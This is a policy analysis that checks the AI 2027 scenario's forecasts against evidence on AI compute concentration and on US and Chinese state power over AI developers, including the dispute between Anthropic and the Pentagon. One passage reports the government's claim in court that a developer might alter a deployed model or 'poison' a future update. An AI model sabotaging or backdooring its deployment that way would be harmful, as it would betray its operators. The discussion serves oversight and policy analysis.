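Outsiders can spot large data centers much more easily than they can tell how the chips inside are used. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many users, but it would look the same in a satellite image if one developer used every chip there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without rules that make sellers identify their customers. Chips rented in other countries are even harder to trace, and smuggled chips may be held in small batches in ordinary data centers.

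A second CDZ-sized campus would be difficult to hide because it would need a very large power supply and rows of cooling equipment. In *AI 2027*, however, the companies begin pooling their research while most of their machines stay where they are. That kind of pooling could begin with a few meetings and shared passwords, which would not be visible in satellite images.

The national network could make it easier for Beijing to reserve capacity for one developer later, because its monitoring platform would already show officials where most of the country's AI chips were and how busy they were. Training across distant sites would still be limited, but the developer could keep the largest site for training and run experiments and copies of its models almost anywhere else.

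## How concentrated AI compute has become

No Chinese site or company has anything like the CDZ's share of the country's chips. *AI 2027* also predicts shares of global compute, which Dean worked out in the scenario's supplement. Epoch AI has since estimated how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, who owns them and who uses them. Its estimates are fairly close to the predictions for private companies but far from those for governments.

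### Two ratios

It helps to measure private concentration and state control separately:

Largest effort's share = compute that the biggest single effort uses ÷ all AI compute in the world

State-directed share = compute whose use the state decides ÷ all AI compute in the country

An "effort" here is one developer, or several that pool their research. The two ratios can change independently. If one company rented 60 percent of the world's chips on the open market, the first ratio would be 60 percent and the second could still be zero. If a ministry ran every AI computer in a small country, the second ratio would be 100 percent and the first would barely change.

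### Dean's forecast

Dean forecast the world's stock of AI compute through 2027 and called this part of the work "uncertain but informed".

| Year | World stock at year's end (H100e) | Chips made that year (H100e) | Spending on AI data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5 million | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | 11 million | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | 25 million | $600 billion |
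| 2027 | 100 million | 60 million | $1 trillion |

The growth rate has two components. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and manufacturers to produce 1.65 times as much chip area, which together give about 2.25 times as much compute a year. The leading AI company would grow faster, because its share of the total would also rise by about 1.5 times a year:

2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year

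Dean forecast that the leading company would have about 40 times as much compute at the end of 2027 as three years earlier, because the world stock would grow about 10-fold and the company's share of it about 4-fold. Dean's example was OpenAI, whose share would rise from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to as much as 20 percent. The forecast's summary gives a share of 15 to 20 percent for each of the largest two or three companies.

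This rise doesn't depend on government action, since Dean expected revenue from AI products to grow quickly and cloud companies such as Microsoft to build data centers in response. Only the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* adds a large government intervention. In that ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five competitors' AGI programs and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent.

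Dean expected the opposite pattern in China. The country's share of world compute would stay at about 12 or 13 percent, but by the end of 2027 about 90 percent of that compute would serve AGI development under a single national effort. The forecast is inconsistent about the starting point, putting the share of China's compute devoted to AGI in late 2024 at 20 percent in one passage and 40 percent in another. Dean probably intended 20 percent, because the forecast also puts China's AGI work at 2 or 3 percent of world compute at the start, and 40 percent of 13 percent would be about 5 percent. In either case, China's state-directed share would have to rise sharply in three years.

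### The total was about right

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) had been sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were in operation by then. Dean's forecast of 18 million falls between the two figures.

A gap of 10 percent means little in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because most of its 90 percent ranges span a factor of about two. The paper relies mainly on chip companies' revenue, reported prices and analysts' estimates, since manufacturers rarely publish exact sales. Its estimates are most certain for Nvidia, which has disclosed some of its shipments, and least certain for Amazon's Trainium chips. It leaves out some smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract retired chips.

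Dean also got close partly because a higher starting estimate offset lower expected growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Dean started from 8.5 million, including about 2 million from before 2023, and expected the stock to roughly double.

Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026 will be too low if growth continues at anything like the recent rate. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Extending that rate through 2026 gives a stock of about 53 million H100e, and another tripling would give 60 million. Growth shows some signs of slowing, but they aren't statistically significant. Spending has also run ahead of the forecast. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during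 the year, about what Dean expected for 2027.

### Owning chips and using them

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, about 5 million H100e or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share is already above the 15 to 20 percent that Dean forecast for the leading AI company in 2027, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Google rents many of its chips to other companies and uses some for services such as search and advertising. Google DeepMind, which develops its frontier models, probably gets less than half of Google's compute.

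OpenAI, by contrast, owns almost no chips but was probably the largest user at the end of 2025. The estimates of use below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each median by 16 million and by 12 million H100e, Epoch AI's two estimates of how much compute was operating.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 percent range | Share of operating compute |
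|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

The largest effort's share of world compute was therefore about 11 to 15 percent, or 8 to 18 percent across the full range for OpenAI's compute. Dean forecast that the leading company would use about 9 percent of world compute between July 2025 and February 2026, which was close and perhaps a little low.

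OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share grew about 1.5-fold, the rate Dean had assumed. If its share grew by only a third a year, it would rise from 11 percent to about 19 percent by the end of 2027.

These estimates vary in quality. The OpenAI estimate starts from the power capacity that the company disclosed. As a check, Epoch AI also worked backward from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate relies mostly on a memo from a competitor, OpenAI, telling its investors how much power Anthropic had. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, so the ranges for their AI developers are wider. The OpenAI estimate also probably excludes the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them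 could raise the estimate by up to a quarter.

To estimate ownership, Epoch AI instead starts with Nvidia's statement to investors that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design for themselves.

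Ownership of AI computers matters if a government wants to seize them, but who is ahead in AI depends more on who uses them. A company can quickly gain the use of computers that another company owns. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal required no presidential order, although SpaceX can presumably take the computers back when the contract ends.

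### Is China's share 5 percent or 14?

Published estimates of China's share of world compute differ by a factor of almost three, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's figure for ownership covers chips that companies based in China bought legally or that Huawei made. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at about 3 percent of the world stock. ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about European AI, measures electrical power. This makes China's share look larger because its chips do less computing per watt.

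| What the estimate covers | China's share of the world | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from trade and production data | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Data-center power | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| Everything Chinese companies can use, including abroad | About 14% | ChinaTalk |

Dean's 12 to 13 percent is most comparable with the last row, because it includes chips in Malaysia and Singapore that Chinese companies probably use. On that basis, the forecast was good. But ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e has a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or 9 to 24 percent of the world total.

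About 1 million of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to China are chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, often from foreign owners. Beijing could direct how the companies use these chips, but it couldn't move them to a site like the CDZ, and Washington could try to cut off access. Without them, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world total, which is probably a better measure of what a national project could physically gather.

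### Half of 12 percent

In *AI 2027*, the collective led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's compute by mid-2026. With China at 12 percent of the world total, the collective's share is:

0.50 × 0.12 = 0.06, or 6 percent of world compute

On Dean's path the world would have had about 27 million H100e in mid-2026, so the collective would have used about 1.6 million, slightly less than OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

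Epoch AI doesn't divide Chinese compute among companies, but ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok, is a strong candidate for the largest holder. It spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That would have bought roughly 150,000 H100e at the average price China paid for the weakened H20, or roughly 600,000 if ByteDance had spent it all on Blackwell systems for data centers abroad, at about $50,000 per chip.

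ByteDance also had chips from earlier years, but the higher figure is probably close to the most it could have had. Epoch AI thinks the five American developers had more compute than any others, and the smallest of them, SpaceXAI, used about 615,000 H100e. The largest Chinese effort therefore probably had no more than about 3 percent of the chips sold worldwide, half the collective's share in the scenario. Huawei's Horinger campus, with 81,000 H100e, would have been 0.4 percent of the end-2025 total.

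The largest state-owned holder with a published total may be China Mobile. In July 2026 it reported just over 107 exaflops of AI computing, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). If the company counts 16-bit operations, as the national total seems to, that is about 108,000 H100e:

107 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 108,000

China Mobile would then have about 5 percent of China's official AI compute. If the country's two other state telecom companies each had as much, the state-directed share would be about 15 percent, plus whatever local governments control in their own computing centers. The true figure is probably well above zero and well below the scenario's 50 percent, and it would have to rise very fast to reach 90 percent by the end of 2027.

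### The Energy Department's share

The same arithmetic works for the US government. Equinox and Solstice, the Energy Department's two new Nvidia systems, should together provide about 275,000 H100e:

275,000 ÷ 20 million ≈ 1.4 percent of world compute

This overstates the government's share, because Solstice has no delivery date and the world total is growing quickly. Equinox and Solstice would be about half a percent of a stock of 53 million H100e. The calculation leaves out Lux, Mission and Vision, but even if those three together matched Solstice, the total would be only 2.6 percent of the end-2025 stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it ships as much computing power as Equinox and Solstice combined in about 13 days.

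About 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, or some 14 million H100e by the end of 2025. The two machines would be 1.9 percent of that. Intelligence agencies may add to this state-directed share. If the $9 billion that the White House approved for their AI work all went to data centers, it would buy roughly 280,000 H100e at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt and raise the share to about 4 percent. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the share would be about 71 percent (50 percent of world compute, out of the 70 percent that is in the United States), if OpenBrain's Oversight Committee counts as the state.

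### How much of this is the work of governments?

Private spending accounts for almost all of the concentration of AI compute among companies. Five American technology companies raised their share of the world's AI compute by eight percentage points in less than two years, mostly by spending their own profits. A June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they are increasingly borrowing as well. Federal land, faster permits and state tax exemptions have helped them build, but smaller competitors can use many of the same measures.

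*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities had a shrinking share of the world's AI supercomputing power even before the largest of these data centers opened. Many governments are now promoting "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Despite the name, companies own most of the computers in these projects.

Private companies in China also outspend the state, though by less than in the United States. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* cites a forecast that Chinese cloud companies will invest about $105 billion in AI in 2026, compared with more than $700 billion by the largest American ones. China Mobile's entire capital budget for the year is $19.7 billion, according to Yicai's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*, and much of that still goes to telephone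 networks. Beijing's draft 2-trillion-yuan plan could narrow the gap, since it would add $59 billion a year, more than half of the cloud companies' forecast investment.

Equinox, Solstice and three state telecom companies of China Mobile's size would together have about 600,000 H100e. That is 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and a considerably smaller share of today's. The estimate is rough and leaves out some government machines, but the true figure would have to be more than twenty times higher to match the five companies' 71 percent.

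Governments have had more effect on how compute is divided between countries. US export controls blocked legal sales of the best chips to China, and the share of compute that Chinese companies own has fallen. Beijing's restrictions on foreign chips probably contributed too. Without these policies, ByteDance and its competitors would almost certainly have bought more chips, so some of the American lead results from state action even though private companies own the machines.

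Private spending could push concentration among developers past Dean's forecast. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's operating compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and chip production or financing could slow both companies well before then.

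## Government power over the AI companies

Governments control only a small share of the world's AI compute, but they could take charge of AI by directing the companies that use the rest. The main scenarios depend more on this power than on public ownership of chips. During 2025 the US government became a customer of four AI developers and a shareholder in a chipmaker. In 2026 it tried to make one of those developers change its terms, and the dispute went to two federal courts.

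### Four contracts and a stake in Intel

The Pentagon's AI office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "other transaction" agreements, the type that *AI 2027* had guessed the Pentagon would use. The companies were to develop prototypes for combat and office work, including AI agents that could carry out multi-step tasks. Together the four agreements were worth at most $800 million, about 2.6 percent of the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus. The Pentagon initially committed about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million.

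These contracts let the Pentagon decide what it buys, how it tests a model and where in the military people use it, but not what a developer trains next or who else the developer sells to. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which it needed for classified projects, after 18 months of vetting. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, everyone who works on the models needs a clearance.

In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 10 percent of Intel, using grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent at a fixed price, but only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The deal therefore discourages Intel from selling the factories and leaves almost every other decision to its managers. The president's influence over Intel is probably clearer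 from an episode two weeks before the deal than from the stake itself. Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then dropped the demand after they met.

Intel doesn't train frontier models, so the government's stake in the company gave it no say over AGI research. But the stake set a precedent for taking shares in return for a subsidy. A developer that accepted a large federal grant might now expect the government to ask for shares too.

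### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is probably the strongest existing US law for directing AI companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between the Act's different powers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the paper also finds serious arguments for the government.

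The first power, priority, lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. If a developer's servers were full, it would have to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. Officials use this power regularly, including for software.

The second power goes much further, letting the president require a capable company to accept a contract and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian factories. It has barely used that power since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

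A separate part of the act lets the government collect information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training and safety tests.

| Demand on an AI company | Power | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | Priority | Well established |
| Report on training and tests | Information gathering | Biden used it; Trump revoked the order |
| Supply an existing model without its usual contract limits | Priority or allocation | Disputed, perhaps leaning toward the government |
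| Retrain a model without its safeguards | Compelled contract | Disputed, and harder for the government |
| Give most AI chips to one project | Allocation | The text may allow it; nobody has tried |
| Merge with a competitor | None clear | Would probably need consent or a new law |

Lawyers disagree mostly about what counts as a new product. If the government demanded Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without the contract terms that restrict its use, it could argue that the model and its weights are the same and only the terms of sale differ. Anthropic could answer that it sells no such service to anyone. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favors the government in this case.

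Forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts are often skeptical when an agency finds a vast power in vague wording, and a company could argue that its training choices are speech. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused the request, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law.

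Chips matter most for a national AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the act, read literally, appears to let the government claim enough compute to shut out other developers, but notes that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The act still gives some antitrust protection to companies that make voluntary agreements for national defense. It could therefore help willing competitors work together, as they do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but it's poorly suited to merging companies that refuse.

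The main powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done many times. The extension in force in early 2026 ran through September of that year, and the grades at the end of this section assume another renewal after that.

### "All lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon seem to have worked together well until the autumn of 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out the history ("Department of War" is the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, which it restricted for ordinary customers, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic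 could neither see nor block what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment with Anthropic, the Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law was written before AI could assemble scattered data about millions of people. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

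The Pentagon refused the assurances partly because it thought Congress and the courts, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time for an exception. If his account is right, a commander would understandably not want to depend on that call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

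The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made the general case well. It accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable principle for choosing suppliers, but it gives less support to punishing one that refuses, particularly as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

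On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

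Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the same time.

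Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. Michael emailed the company new contract language the next day and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides never reached a deal, and Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The California case concerned a 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems, as well as the wider bans. The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

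In late March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government actions challenged in her court while the case went on. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington declined to do the same. Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during an active conflict. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Anthropic lost its Pentagon work but could still serve other agencies. Contractors couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

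Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went strongly in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused the 2010 law and had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business. She based much of her reasoning on the way the government's explanations had changed. It first warned that Anthropic could alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to models once the military had installed them, the government argued that the company might "poison" a future update. Lin also noted that agencies had kept discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, and that the National Security Agency was deploying it, according to news reports.

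Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding the exclusion under the 2018 law by a 2–1 vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that Hegseth had stayed within the statute and the Constitution because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. At the argument in May, Katsas had worried that the model might not "work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies to every large AI model, as the government conceded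 in California. If it is enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon could probably exclude any company that supplies one.

The courts disagreed partly because the cases involved different laws. They also disagreed about the Constitution and about how far to trust the Pentagon's account, and a higher court may have to settle those questions.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed decisions favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,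 2026).

### Was it a step toward central control?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was mostly about procurement. They disagreed about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's product, and the Pentagon went to other suppliers when Anthropic didn't accept its terms. The Pentagon never asked for Anthropic's weights, its training methods or a seat on its board. The administration probably wasn't trying to bring the leading developers into one project, since it expelled one of them.

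An ordinary customer can't tell a supplier's other customers to leave. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the legal blog Notice & Comment, points out that the Pentagon did more than wind down its relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Hegseth's announcement could have done even more harm if companies had followed it literally. Anthropic rents most of its computers from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which also sell to the military. A ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic would have made them choose between it and the Pentagon, and could have cut a frontier developer off from its compute without any act of Congress.

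Lin's ruling removed that threat, at least for now. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the government with a narrower power to exclude developers it doesn't trust from military work. Rozenshtein wrote in February that other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. The threat of exclusion may therefore shape how the military uses AI across the whole industry, even though it didn't work on Anthropic.

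The episode gave the state more influence over military uses of AI but almost none over research. It also weakens the assumption in *AI 2027* that the leading developer would accept each new contract term, because a real developer refused, sued the government and kept operating.

### Talk of nationalization, and a voluntary accord

Nationalization was discussed more often in Washington in 2026, including in Senator Blackburn's draft bill and in the R Street Institute's arguments against the idea. Such talk became harder to dismiss after the Anthropic dispute, in which the president threatened to use his "full power" against the company. Still, nobody in the administration is known to have proposed buying or seizing a frontier developer. A president who tried to seize one without authority from Congress would also face the 1952 Supreme Court decision that stopped President Truman from taking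 over the steel mills that way.

The administration chose a much milder measure, a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that Trump and six companies signed on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Anthropic had lost to the government in court four days earlier. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

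In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force's best-known work so far is carrying out the accord, though its name suggests a large government AI project. On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, but the accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

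The accord gets a rating of "none" for compulsion because a company would break no law by refusing, though one that had watched the Anthropic dispute might not feel entirely free to refuse.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could give the government much stronger powers, but it has been slow. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three larger proposals on frontier AI were open by early December, and none of them has become law.

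*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who tests the models | Main power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
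| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer, with one other Democrat and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, release blocks, emergency halts and limits on the growth of capabilities |

The SAFE AI Act would change the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Testing this early matters because in *AI 2027* the most dangerous models speed up research inside the company for months before any public release. The government could also require a developer to limit how fast its models improve and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Developers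 would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

On the five questions, the act would bring compulsion close to "full", because the government could stop some AI development. It would leave ownership and commercial decisions with the companies. It wouldn't pool research either, because competing developers would learn nothing about one another, although the evaluators might learn a great deal about several of them. The act would give the government control in order to slow a company down when its models looked dangerous, whereas in the scenarios the government gains more control over AI companies partly to stay ahead of China.

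The emergency halts would become available almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, those provisions would not begin until the second half of 2028. The sponsors must also reintroduce the bill in January, when a new Congress meets and unfinished bills expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

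The MONITOR bill might change less than it seems to. Hashim and colleagues say that approval before release is, in effect, already the Trump administration's approach, though the June 2026 order only invites companies to give the government early access. If they are right, informal pressure already gets companies to do much of what the bill would require. A law would still make a difference, because companies could challenge it in court more easily than an unwritten expectation.

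### The Chinese state and its AI companies

China's government already has the legal power to hold up a public AI release, which the American proposals would create in the United States. Under rules from 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many AI services to the public. The rules deal mostly with political content and don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

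Other Chinese laws give the state broader powers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and facilities during a declared mobilization, much like the requisition power in the US Defense Production Act (DPA) that lapsed in 1953. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has used either law to obtain a frontier model.

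The Communist Party also has branches inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever an organization has at least three party members, and China's company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, but the branch in a private AI developer usually has no such formal role. Outsiders can rarely tell whether such a branch mostly holds study sessions or passes on what officials want.

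State shareholdings are easier to see. In 2021 a firm backed by the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The US government got no director for its 10 percent of Intel, so the size of a stake is a poor measure of influence. Chinese local governments invest mainly to attract companies. In March 2025, state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into the developer Zhipu within a few weeks. Competition between cities for the same company does little to centralize AI, although it leaves the state with more shares.

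The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, China was limiting the movements of AI staff two years before the American government does so in *AI 2027*. Such limits keep knowledge inside the country without bringing researchers from different companies together.

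Chinese executives also remember what happened to Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In November 2020, regulators stopped its stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. Ant had much less chance of winning in court than Anthropic. An executive who expects to lose a dispute with the government will probably agree before officials give an order, so the lack of open disputes in China is weak evidence that companies are free to refuse.

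### Compulsion and pooling in the two countries

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What can the state compel? | Partial: priority for government orders, with broader powers that are mostly untested | Partial in normal times: security reviews and help for intelligence agencies. Close to full in a declared mobilization |
| Is research pooled? | None among frontier developers | Partial: developers publish many of their models and the state supports shared datasets, but companies keep competing |

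The United States and China both get a "partial" grade for compulsion, but their companies are in very different positions. An American company can sue the government and has some chance of winning. Chinese companies have so little protection if they refuse a demand that the formal rules are a less useful guide to what officials can get.

The American grade for pooling does not count the Genesis Mission, in which developers contribute tools to a shared science program without showing one another their methods. China's developers can learn more from each other, but mainly because they publish their weights. As far as outsiders know, neither government has made rival developers share unreleased models. Beijing could probably arrange such sharing by giving a few companies instructions, while Washington would need willing companies, a very broad reading of the Defense Production Act or a new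 law.

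## Which forecasts have fallen due

Neither government has merged its AI companies, but this counts against a forecast only if the merger was due by now. Most of the government steps in *AI 2027* are set in 2027, and Aschenbrenner expected The Project by the end of 2028. All the steps due by December 2026 come from *AI 2027*, and most concern China.

### Steps due by December 2026

| Step in *AI 2027* | Due | Result | Reason |
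|---|---|---|---|
| China's leader commits fully to a race for AGI | Mid-2026 | Not met | Beijing mainly promotes the use of AI and restricts the best foreign chips |
| Chinese developers share research through a state mechanism | Mid-2026 | Unobservable | There is no public sign of it, but early sharing would be easy to hide |
| One collective uses almost half of China's compute | Mid-2026 | Not met | Several companies compete, and the largest probably uses well under half |
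| Over 80 percent of China's new chips go to the CDZ | Mid-2026 | Not met | No known site comes close |
| Chinese intelligence prepares to steal a leading model | Mid-2026 | Unobservable | Such planning would be secret |
| The Pentagon starts contracting directly with the leading developer (PDF) | Late 2026 | Met | Contracts began in June 2025 |
| The Pentagon greatly expands this contracting (web version) | Late 2026 | Partly met | It made new deals, some for classified work, but expelled Anthropic |

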